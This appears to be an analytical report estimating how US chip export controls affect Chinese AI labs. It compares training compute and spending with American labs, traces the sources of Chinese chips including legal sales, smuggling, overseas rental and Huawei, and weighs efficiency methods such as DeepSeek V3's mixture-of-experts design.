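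On those numbers, K3 took a little over twice LongCat's compute and about a quarter of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model. Under the assumptions of the 83-day example, it needed about 9,600 H100s for 83 days, or 5,000 for a little over five months. 腾讯科技 guesses that Moonshot has several thousand chips of that generation, but not many of Nvidia's newer rack-sized systems. Moonshot could therefore have done the final run, but only by using most of its chips for months.

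No American lab publishes comparable figures for 2026, but we can roughly estimate what OpenAI could do from its total fleet. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and roughly half its compute that year went to research and training. In 2024, about a tenth of its research spending went to the final runs of released models. If that share still held, OpenAI could complete about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of final runs in 83 days, or eight to nine times K3's compute. It might split that among several models, so its largest single run could be much closer to K3's.

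A single run also needs its chips close together, and China's largest sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

### The gap in total compute

In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, estimated that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese labs, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). That was an insider's impression, but it can be checked against the detailed accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two companies combined.

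| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Serving as a share of compute | 40% | 21% | 5% |

The figures come from Epoch AI, which took Anthropic's from press reports of its projections near the end of the year. Scaled up to a full year, MiniMax's compute bill would be about $240 million and Z.ai's about $380 million. Anthropic spent 28 times as much as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Z.ai. OpenAI spent even more, probably around $17 billion in 2025, since Epoch describes its planned $50 billion for 2026 as roughly triple its 2025 spending. OpenAI's total is 40 to 70 times as much as either Chinese company's.

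So Lin's range fits the two start-ups well. It is harder to check for Alibaba, which runs its own data centres and does not report how much of their capacity Qwen uses. For DeepSeek, the only figure is Liang's 20,000 chips. He told investors that DeepSeek was trying to catch up with American labs using a twentieth of their compute, but at the end of 2025 OpenAI's fleet was nearly ninety times as large as DeepSeek's. The fleet of SpaceX's AI division, the smallest of the five American labs that Epoch tracks, was about thirty times as large. Liang may have been comparing only the compute used for training.

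The compute gap between US and Chinese labs is larger than the gap between the two countries. Epoch estimates that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Chinese compute seems to be spread over more owners, including state telecoms companies and businesses such as Meituan, so no single lab can use much of it. The 10% excludes chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.

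American spending is also growing quickly. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. That spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A Chinese lab would have to triple or quadruple its compute every year to keep the ratio where it is.

### Experiments, final runs and users

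The final training run of a released model uses only a small part of a lab's compute. Labs also use compute for smaller test runs, for producing synthetic training data, and for models they never release. Denain and Wu compared the research spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed with the estimated cost of the models each company released about a quarter later. They estimated a model's cost by dividing its training FLOP by the useful FLOP a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

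Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's, close to the 9.6% found earlier for OpenAI in 2024. Over a year, MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs and Z.ai about $27 million, while OpenAI spent roughly $500 million, more than fifteen times as much as either. Because these totals cover all the models each company released, they are the clearest sign that Chinese start-ups' runs are smaller.

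The percentages are less certain. A video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and without the Hailuo family, final runs' share at the company falls to about 12%. Z.ai's disclosed figure covers only compute it bought from others, so its true research spending is higher and final runs' share is lower. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs and idle time, so final runs would make up a larger share if measured in FLOP instead of dollars.

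If final runs take such a small share of compute, a lab that loses chips can protect its next model by cutting experiments. The release date and the size of the run would not change at first, but the lab would test fewer ideas, and its models would be worse a generation or two later. A lab that follows others can skip some experiments, since it knows what has worked elsewhere. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this and found weak support. MiniMax uses a larger share of its compute for final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai, which is also well behind the frontier, does not.

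The accounts also cast some doubt on Lin's claim that meeting daily demand took "the vast majority" of Chinese labs' compute. In 2025 MiniMax spent nearly four times as much on research and training as on serving users, and Z.ai about twenty times as much. But Lin was describing a company with a large cloud business and many more users, and he spoke several months after these figures end. By then demand for Z.ai's coding product had overwhelmed its servers and led it to cap new sign-ups.

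Moonshot had the same trouble with K3. On 19 July 2026, three days after the model's release, it stopped accepting new subscribers, saying that demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached its capacity. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its GPUs "are feeling it", and reports that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. Moonshot put all its existing compute into serving current subscribers and promised to reopen subscriptions in batches, according to 钛媒体's *Kimi K3爆火引发"算力荒"，"不着急上市"的杨植麒急了？*.

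Raising the price is another way to ration a model. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, against $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, as Fortune reported, though Fable costs $50. A larger model costs more to run, so K3's price alone doesn't show a shortage. Higher prices may also do little to reduce use. Liang told investors that raising DeepSeek's prices by half, or even doubling them, would make little difference to how much people used its models. If other Chinese labs face similar demand, higher prices would bring in money without reducing the load on their servers, and capping sign-ups would work better.

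A surge in demand can overload any lab, with or without export controls, and Anthropic also had to look for more compute as its user numbers grew. The controls change how quickly a Chinese lab can add capacity afterwards.

### Money or chips

Chinese labs would also train smaller models if they had less money. A June commentary in Fortune (2026) lists tighter capital and smaller domestic profits alongside limited access to chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Caixin Global (2025) reports that Z.ai lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million in the first half of 2025, and that several other Chinese start-ups gave up training their own foundation models as costs rose. In that period Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue on research compute, which it could do only while investors kept funding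 it.

National spending totals show the same pattern. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race* estimates that American technology companies have spent more than $865 billion on AI infrastructure since 2022 and Chinese ones about $67 billion. It cautions that the Chinese figure may be too low, because state telecoms companies and many smaller firms also build data centres. The ratio is about thirteen to one, but if, as McGuire argues, Chinese companies spend less because they cannot buy the chips, it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

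By 2026 investors were no longer reluctant to fund Chinese labs. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including about 20 billion yuan from Liang, according to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). Moonshot raised $2 billion in May and then $3.5 billion in an oversubscribed round. Fortune (2026) reported that one listed Chinese lab with revenue of $106 million was at times worth more than HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion). DeepSeek also sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, and Liang said it could charge more, which a company short of cash would probably do.

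Under the cost formula, the main training run of K3 would cost roughly $61 million at rental prices with the midpoints of Denain and Wu's assumptions, and $29 million to $135 million across their range. Cunningham puts the final run at a fifth or less of the cost of a whole development programme, so the programme might cost around $300 million. Moonshot's latest funding round would pay for a dozen such programmes, so if its next model is no larger than K3, lack of money will not be the reason.

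Moonshot's $3.5 billion would cover Anthropic's compute spending for about a month, and DeepSeek's $7.4 billion would cover it for about ten weeks. Even without export controls, these companies could not have bought chips on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic. The controls can explain why a well-funded Chinese lab does not train a model several times the size of K3, but they explain only part of a twenty- or fifty-fold gap in total compute.

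DeepSeek and Moonshot raised most of this money in the middle of 2026, too late to affect the models they had already released. Lack of capital therefore explains start-ups' small runs in 2024 and 2025 better than those in 2026. It is a weaker explanation for the technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which could have paid for larger runs throughout. Tencent's executives were complaining of a compute shortage while its capital spending was rising steeply.

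The length of a training run could help distinguish a shortage of money from a shortage of chips. Renting 10,000 chips for 165 days costs about the same as renting 20,000 for 83, so a lab short only of money has no reason to prolong a run. It would rent many chips briefly to train a small model. A lab that has money but cannot find chips would run the few it has for as long as it could accept. Long runs on small clusters would therefore point to a shortage of chips. This evidence is weaker if a lab owns its cluster or has to sign a long lease to get one, and labs such as Moonshot and Meituan have not published how long their runs took.

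The two shortages are also linked. When Moonshot closed K3 to new subscribers for lack of chips, it lost some revenue that could have paid for its next model. Smuggled chips and Chinese substitutes also tend to cost more for the same amount of useful work, so the controls may reduce how much compute a lab can afford even if it can still get some.

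## Where Chinese labs get their chips

Chinese labs have five ways to get AI chips: stockpiling them before each new rule, legally buying weaker ones, smuggling, renting them abroad, and buying from Chinese makers such as Huawei. The more of the lost American supply these methods replaced, the less the controls could have delayed the labs' models.

Different types of chips can be counted together in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The simplest conversion compares arithmetic speed. An H800 or H200 counts as one H100, an A100 as 0.32 and an H20 as 0.15. Huawei's Ascend 910B counts as 0.38 and its successor, the 910C, as 0.76. These ratios come from the makers' specifications, and actual performance can be worse. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100. This conversion also undervalues the H20 for running models for users.

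### Stockpiles

The best-documented stockpile is DeepSeek's 10,000 A100s, which it bought before the restrictions began. They equal about 3,200 H100s, or a sixth of the equivalent of 20,000 H-series chips that Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek had in May 2026. Under the same assumptions as before, the computation for Kimi K3 would take 83 days on 9,600 H100s and about eight months on DeepSeek's A100s. The stockpile was large in 2022, but it was therefore far too small for a leading Chinese model four years later.

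Nobody outside the companies knows the national total. Stockpiles also overlap with legal sales, because a company that buys extra H800s a month before a ban buys them legally. Counting the two separately would count those chips twice.

Some attempts to stockpile came too late. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed large orders for H20s by early 2025, according to the Epoch AI analysis *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The licence requirement of April 2025 froze those orders.

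### Legal purchases, and the chips Beijing held back

Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about one million chips to China in 2024, mostly H20s and H800s. If all were H20s, they added about 150,000 H100-equivalents. H800s probably made up only a small share because they had needed a licence since late 2023, but if they were a tenth of the chips, the total would be about 235,000 H100-equivalents.

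In 2026 the much faster H200 became the main legal option. By May Washington had licensed about ten companies to buy it, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the retailer JD.com. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Together they could buy up to a million H100-equivalents, several times the computing power of all the chips Nvidia legally delivered to China in 2024.

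Few of the H200s arrived, because China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, also had to clear every purchase. In mid-July a US trade official told a congressional hearing that only a very small number of chips had shipped. The first large deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000. Beijing wanted most of the remaining allowance to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run the chips. At that point Nvidia was reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers.

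Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or 60,000 to 96,000 H200s at an assumed price of $25,000 to $40,000 each. Nvidia said in November that the shipments had stopped, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether Washington, Beijing or Nvidia stopped them.

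These events make it hard to blame every shortage in 2026 on the US controls. From January to August, a Chinese company with a US licence was mostly waiting for its own government. If it had to shrink a model that summer for lack of chips, Beijing was a more immediate cause than the US controls.

However, Beijing's limits may be partly a reaction to the US controls, as may its pressure on DeepSeek to use Huawei chips. A study that treated US rules as the only policy in force would wrongly attribute all of Beijing's restrictions to them, while one that excluded those restrictions would probably understate the effect of the US controls.

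### Smuggling

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a median estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It used indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals and of dealers offering banned chips, and allowed for unreported trade. Most buyers of smuggled chips want chips they cannot buy legally, so the number of chips is probably close to the number of H100-equivalents.

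Blablová and Rahman wrote in the same year that tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips were probably smuggled into China in 2024. That is well below the CNAS median but within its range.

In November 2026, an investigation by The Information put one network's trade at a much larger figure, $7.5 billion or more. The network consists of companies around Alice Huang, a former chief executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. It helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the investigation. The two figures imply a price of about $31,000 a chip, which is plausible for those models.

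The Information reports that the relationship behind these sales goes back to at least 2023, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Selling 240,000 chips over those two and a half years would average nearly 100,000 a year, about 70% of CNAS's median estimate for the whole country, so either this network dominated the trade or the median is too low.

Official cases so far support a smaller number. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron) reports that the US Commerce and Justice Departments have said they noticed suspicious activity at Megaspeed in 2024 and later opened a criminal investigation. Singapore has been investigating the company since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors charged the head of a Chinese electronics company linked to Megaspeed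 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China (ChinaTechNews, *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips*, 2026). The indictment names two other defendants, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

Chinese financial records offer a way to check the number of chips. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) describes central-bank filings in which companies linked to Huang used up to 764 servers and computing modules to raise money. One entry lists 128 servers with eight chips each, at up to $450,000 a server. At that price, the $2.5 billion in the indictment would buy about 5,600 servers holding 44,000 chips. If each of the 764 items held eight chips, they would account for about 6,000 of the 240,000. But the filings cover only equipment that companies borrowed against, so they would miss most purchases.

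The same entry lists the servers' total computing power as 989 PFLOPs (989 × 10¹⁵ operations a second), or about 966 × 10¹² for each of the 1,024 chips. An H20 performs about 148 × 10¹² operations a second and an H100 about 989 × 10¹², so these were almost certainly not H20s. They could have been H800s, which are as fast as H100s at this kind of arithmetic and which Chinese companies could legally import until late 2023. Reuters notes that the filings, which date from 2024, do not show when or how the hardware entered China, or whether it was banned.

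It is harder to find a legal explanation for newer chips. In late November, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that a data centre in the Yangtze River Delta had a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Nvidia launched the Blackwell generation after the 2023 rules, and Trump had declined to allow even a weakened version for China. The rack is good evidence that banned chips reach China, but it has the computing power of only about 180 H100s and gives little indication of how many do.

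Public code has a similar limitation. The Berkeley researchers used the training code of Tencent's Hunyuan-Large to narrow the possible chips to a few types, but they could not tell how many chips Tencent had, who sold them, or whether they were in China.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese lab that rents chips overseas signs a contract with the operator of a data centre in a country such as Malaysia or Indonesia. The operator keeps the chips. The lab's engineers upload their data and code, run the training job from China and download the trained model. No chip enters China, and until November 2026 US rules mostly covered the movement of chips, so the arrangement was legal. McGuire noted in December 2025 that Chinese companies could rent American chips through the cloud but could not own and operate them. He found no evidence of a Chinese company owning and running a large AI cluster outside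 China.

The US government first acted on chips sold to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. The 2023 rules had required licences for these sales, but it became unclear whether they still applied in May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. investingLive (2026) reported that guidance published at the end of May 2026 confirmed that subsidiaries needed licences wherever they were, including in Malaysia. Chinese labs could still rent chips from non-Chinese operators.

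Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted remote access too. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China. The requirement continues after delivery, so an operator also needs a licence if it later starts serving a large Chinese customer.

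"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's faster B200s. A training run of K3's estimated size would take almost three years on 750 H100s, but a lab could still use that many chips to run experiments or to train or serve a small model.

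The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones that work as one. Separate sites below the limit would be of little use for a large training run, because the chips in such a run must constantly exchange results.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos or products to show. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which uses much of its computing power for recommendations. The exemption also requires officials to distinguish recommendation work from language-model training, and the difficulty of making such distinctions was one reason for restricting the chips themselves.

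A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers may therefore need a licence to expand, while an American competitor in Malaysia that meets those conditions does not.

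Operators that were already supplying significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will review applications case by case, so some may succeed. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier such arrangements contestable. An operator worried about liability for past business might leave the Chinese market well before February.

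The first effects appeared within days. Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Tencent gave up some prepaid compute contracts, and Moonshot, which had relied on overseas chips to develop K3, reportedly cancelled its Indonesian deal. Data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere may show little change before the February deadline. Even after that, their revenue would be a poor measure of what Chinese labs have lost, because operators can rent the same chips to other customers.

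Rental is the hardest of the five sources to count, because contracts are private and the national figures for Chinese compute leave out chips in other countries. As an indication of scale, Moonshot's cancelled $150 million contract would have paid for about two and a half training runs the size of K3's, at the midpoint rental cost of $61 million a run. Nobody has published a reliable count of such contracts, so any figure for all Chinese labs would be a guess.

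### Chinese-made chips

According to an estimate cited by Blablová and Rahman, Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, or about 76,000 H100-equivalents. For 2025, McGuire collects estimates ranging from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department's figure) to 400,000. If all were 910Cs, each with 60% of an H100's performance, the total would be 120,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents. McGuire's main scenario for 2026 is a million chips, half of them 910Cs and half from the new Ascend 950 series. That would be at most about 600,000 H100-equivalents, because the 950s have a lower TPP than the 910C.

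Nvidia's output is far larger than Huawei's. McGuire assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and would make 6.75 million in 2026, most of them several times as fast as Huawei's. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as he expects, they would provide about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. His assumptions deliberately favor Huawei, and small errors in them would not change the conclusion.

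Manufacturing is one limit on Huawei. SMIC, its main manufacturer in China, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and still uses a 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Fewer than half of the chips SMIC makes this way reportedly work, compared with about 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. SMIC therefore has to process almost twice as much silicon as TSMC for each working chip, and it cannot easily add equipment.

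The other limit is memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that in 2025 Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the processor. Each 910C uses two dies, so Huawei would have enough for 750,000 chips. But SemiAnalysis expected it to finish only 200,000 to 300,000, because it could not get enough of the high-bandwidth memory that the United States restricted in December 2024.

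A large share of those dies may not have been made in China. McGuire says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and Blablová and Rahman put the number at over two million. TSMC's official customer was another Chinese company, and TSMC maintains that it followed the rules. With enough memory, two to three million dies would make up to 1.5 million 910Cs, or 600,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents. This is more than Huawei produced in 2024 and 2025 together.

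So Huawei's recent output comes partly from another stockpile, of dies made in Taiwan. McGuire thinks that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs, and that this may explain why the Ascend 950 is slower than the chip before it. If he is right, the limits on chipmaking tools will reduce Huawei's output most after the Taiwanese dies run out. The November 2026 rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad, by narrowing the ways a foreign factory can show that a chip is not restricted.

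Price is less of a problem than quantity. Blablová and Rahman found that the 910B, at about $16,000, offered about the same arithmetic speed per dollar as the H100, at about $44,000. But training also depends on memory, software and the links between chips, and a chip that sits idle more often costs more for the same useful work.

Engineers have to write training software for a particular family of chips. Most use Nvidia's CUDA tools, which are twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Developers describe CANN as badly documented and prone to crashes. In a training run on thousands of chips, a crash on one can interrupt all the others, so a fault that would be minor when running a chatbot can delay training by days. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other large customers to port their CUDA code to CANN and keep it running.

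For these reasons, labs have tended to use Huawei chips to serve models and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first of these that a company reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024. As of mid-2025, Huawei's own published training runs had used only several thousand chips.

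Some Chinese labs are turning to Chinese chips. Meituan said it trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 of them in 2026, and DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 for V5. If V5 works, the software problem will have become much smaller, but Huawei will still have to make enough chips.

### How much of the cut these sources replaced

The controls were meant to keep China from getting H100-class chips, so the intended cut was roughly the number Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. Before the controls, China brought in 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, implied that it had made 2 to 2.5 million AI chips in 2024. A similar share of those chips would be about half a million. This estimate treats every chip as an H100, and it is too high if Huang's total includes the million weaker chips that went to China.

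| Source | Best estimate, H100-equivalents | Range | Method | Share of a half-million cut in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | 3,200 for DeepSeek's A100s; no national total | Unknown | A reported purchase, converted by speed | Not countable separately from legal sales |
| Legal sales | 150,000 in 2024; about 80,000 H200s in the quarter to October 2026 | 150,000 to 235,000; 60,000 to 96,000 | Deliveries converted by speed; revenue divided by an assumed price | About 30% |
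| Smuggling | 140,000 in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | CNAS, from reported deals | About 28% |
| Overseas rental | No national total | Unknown | Individual contracts only | Unknown |
| Chinese-made chips | 76,000 in 2024; up to 600,000 in 2026 | 120,000 to 240,000 in 2025 | Estimated output converted by speed | About 15% |

Legal sales, smuggling and Huawei replaced about 73% of the cut in 2024. The share falls to 47% if smuggling was at the bottom of its range. It rises to 122% if smuggling was 300,000 chips and legal sales were at the top of their range, which would mean that the controls had not reduced the total. Including overseas rental would raise all these figures. Huawei would have made some of its chips even without the controls, and excluding those chips would lower the figures.

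The calculation for 2026 depends even more on what China would have bought. Huawei's output and one quarter of H200 sales would replace less than 25% of the cut if China would have bought three million H200s, as in McGuire's scenario, but about two-thirds if it would have bought the million or so that Washington licensed. The first estimate assumes that Chinese companies could have afforded three million chips, and the second assumes that the licensed quantities matched what they wanted. Either assumption could be wrong, and neither estimate includes smuggled or rented chips.

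This uncertainty alone could make an estimate of how far the controls set China back in compute wrong by about eight months. The highest total for Chinese supply in 2024 (611,000 H100-equivalents) is 2.6 times the lowest (236,000), and the compute used in frontier training runs grows about 4.2-fold a year, so the difference equals about eight months of growth. The error in capability is probably smaller. The best Chinese models trailed by about two years in training compute but by only seven months in capability. At the same ratio, eight months of compute would be a little over two months of capability, which is still large compared with a lag of four to eight months.

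National totals can also hide what happens to one lab. If Moonshot lost 10,000 rented H100s in February 2027, China's supply would fall by less than 3% of the 2024 total. But K3 would have needed about that many H100s for 83 days.

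## Whether efficiency and distillation make up for fewer chips

A lab with few chips can still train a strong model if it gets more out of each chip or trains on the answers of another lab's better model. Chinese labs have done both, and either could hide how much the controls have held them back.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips

DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, is the best-documented case. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, using 2,048 H800s. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If every parameter had been active for every token, the same chips would have needed almost three years.

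Most of that saving comes from a design called a mixture of experts, in which, as in Kimi K3, most of the parameters sit in blocks called experts. A routing step scores how well each expert suits a token and sends the token to the eight best of 256. The model is weaker than one that uses all 671 billion parameters for every token, but much stronger than an ordinary 37-billion-parameter model that uses about the same compute.

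The experts sit on different chips, so if the router sends too much work to a few of them, some chips are overloaded while the rest are idle. Labs usually prevent this by penalising uneven routing during training, which makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small number to each expert's score, and after every training step it lowers that number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

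Compressed attention mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. To write each new token, a model uses a set of numbers for every earlier token, which it keeps in the chip's memory. V3 stores a much shorter summary and computes the full set when needed. This shrinks the stored data by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Each chip can therefore handle more users.

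DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where most labs used 16-bit ones. An H800 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second, and the numbers take half the memory. Because 8-bit numbers are less exact, DeepSeek kept higher precision where rounding errors would have spoiled training. The US limits do not capture this gain because TPP adjusts for the length of the numbers, so it is the same for 8-bit and 16-bit work.

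The US rules directly imposed only one handicap on the H800, its slower links between chips. Because the model's experts were spread over many servers, chips had to pass data to each other at every layer. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips sent data for one part of a batch while calculating on another, which avoided most of the waiting. Its engineers also cut memory use enough to avoid splitting individual matrix multiplications across several chips, which would have required sending much more data.

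The reported chip-hours imply that each H800 completed about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 34% of its 16-bit peak. That is close to what a lab would expect from unrestricted H100s, so the engineers seem to have avoided most of the slowdown that the slower links would have caused. The same rate is only about 17% of the 8-bit peak.

V3 still fits the usual relation between compute and model size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to V3's published size and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours for training, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

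### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek calculated its $5.576 million cost figure by multiplying 2.788 million H800-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main training run accounts for 96% of the hours. Most of the rest went to extending the length of text the model can handle, and only 5,000 hours went to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

The widely reported cost of DeepSeek V3's final training run covers only chip rental. It leaves out salaries and, as DeepSeek stated at the time, earlier research and test runs. If the final run took between 10% and 23% of research compute spending, as final runs did at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI, the research compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. That is roughly four to ten times the reported figure, but still very little by American standards.

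The NSA, CISA and FBI object to the $5.576 million figure for a different reason. In a joint advisory of September 2026, they called it misleading because it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek had extracted from American models. The agencies list the models they think DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, including GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it cannot have helped to train the original version of either model, though it could have contributed to later updates such as V3.2. Because the agencies do not separate the versions, the advisory is poor evidence about how DeepSeek built the model that the figure describes.

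### Bigger models that use a smaller part of themselves

Chinese labs took V3's approach further in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the mixture of experts for V4 but dropped V3's cap on how many servers could receive a token's data, and reorganised the training work to stay efficient. DeepSeek also replaced V3's attention with a hybrid of two more heavily compressed kinds, according to NVIDIA's model card (2026). The table's parameter counts for V4 come from Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026), and its last column assumes one byte per parameter.

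| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | 80 GB chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 20 |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0, 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | 3.0% | 20 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3, 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 35 |

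Between V3 and V4-Pro, total parameters grew 2.4-fold but the arithmetic per token grew by only a third. The design saves arithmetic by using more memory, because chips must hold every parameter, including those a given token doesn't need. Export controls also restrict high-bandwidth memory, so Chinese labs have reduced their need for one scarce resource by using more of another. Even with V4's efficient design, DeepSeek acknowledged at launch that a lack of high-end compute was limiting how many requests V4-Pro could handle, according to Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here* (2026).

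Z.ai said in November that a new design let GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models of two to three trillion, The Business Times reported. But total parameters are a poor guide to training compute, so the claim does not show that GLM-5.4 needed only a third or a quarter as many chips. It is also Z.ai's own assessment, and CAISI had found that the company's earlier GLM-5.2 fell well short of Z.ai's claims on a private coding test. Z.ai does not seem to regard the design as a substitute for size, because it was still working on its overdue flagship, GLM-5.5, at roughly three trillion parameters.

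### Multiplying compute by efficiency

A lab that gets three times as much from each chip can lose two-thirds of its chips and be no worse off, as long as its competitors don't also become more efficient. The best example for people who think efficiency cancels the controls is V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks.

What a lab can achieve depends roughly on its compute multiplied by its efficiency. Suppose an American lab has ten times the compute of a Chinese lab, and the Chinese lab then triples its efficiency. The last column converts the ratio into time, using the 4.2-fold yearly growth of frontier training runs.

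| Stage | Chinese lab | American lab | Ratio | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal efficiency | 1 × 1 = 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 | 19 months |
| Chinese lab triples its efficiency | 1 × 3 = 3 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 3.3 | 10 months |
| American lab adopts the method | 1 × 3 = 3 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 | 19 months |

The Chinese lab's efficiency advantage lasts only until its rival adopts the same method, and DeepSeek and its peers publish their methods along with their models. To stay three times as efficient as its rival, the Chinese lab would have to keep finding new methods faster than the rival copied them.

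Epoch AI doubts that any lab short of compute can make up for it with more efficient methods. Testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute, so a lab with more of it can try more ideas. Richer labs can also pay researchers more, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Some methods, including the Transformer design behind nearly all language models, also save more compute the larger the run. The best counterargument is that a lab with small runs loses less when a risky design fails, so it can try designs that a frontier lab would avoid.

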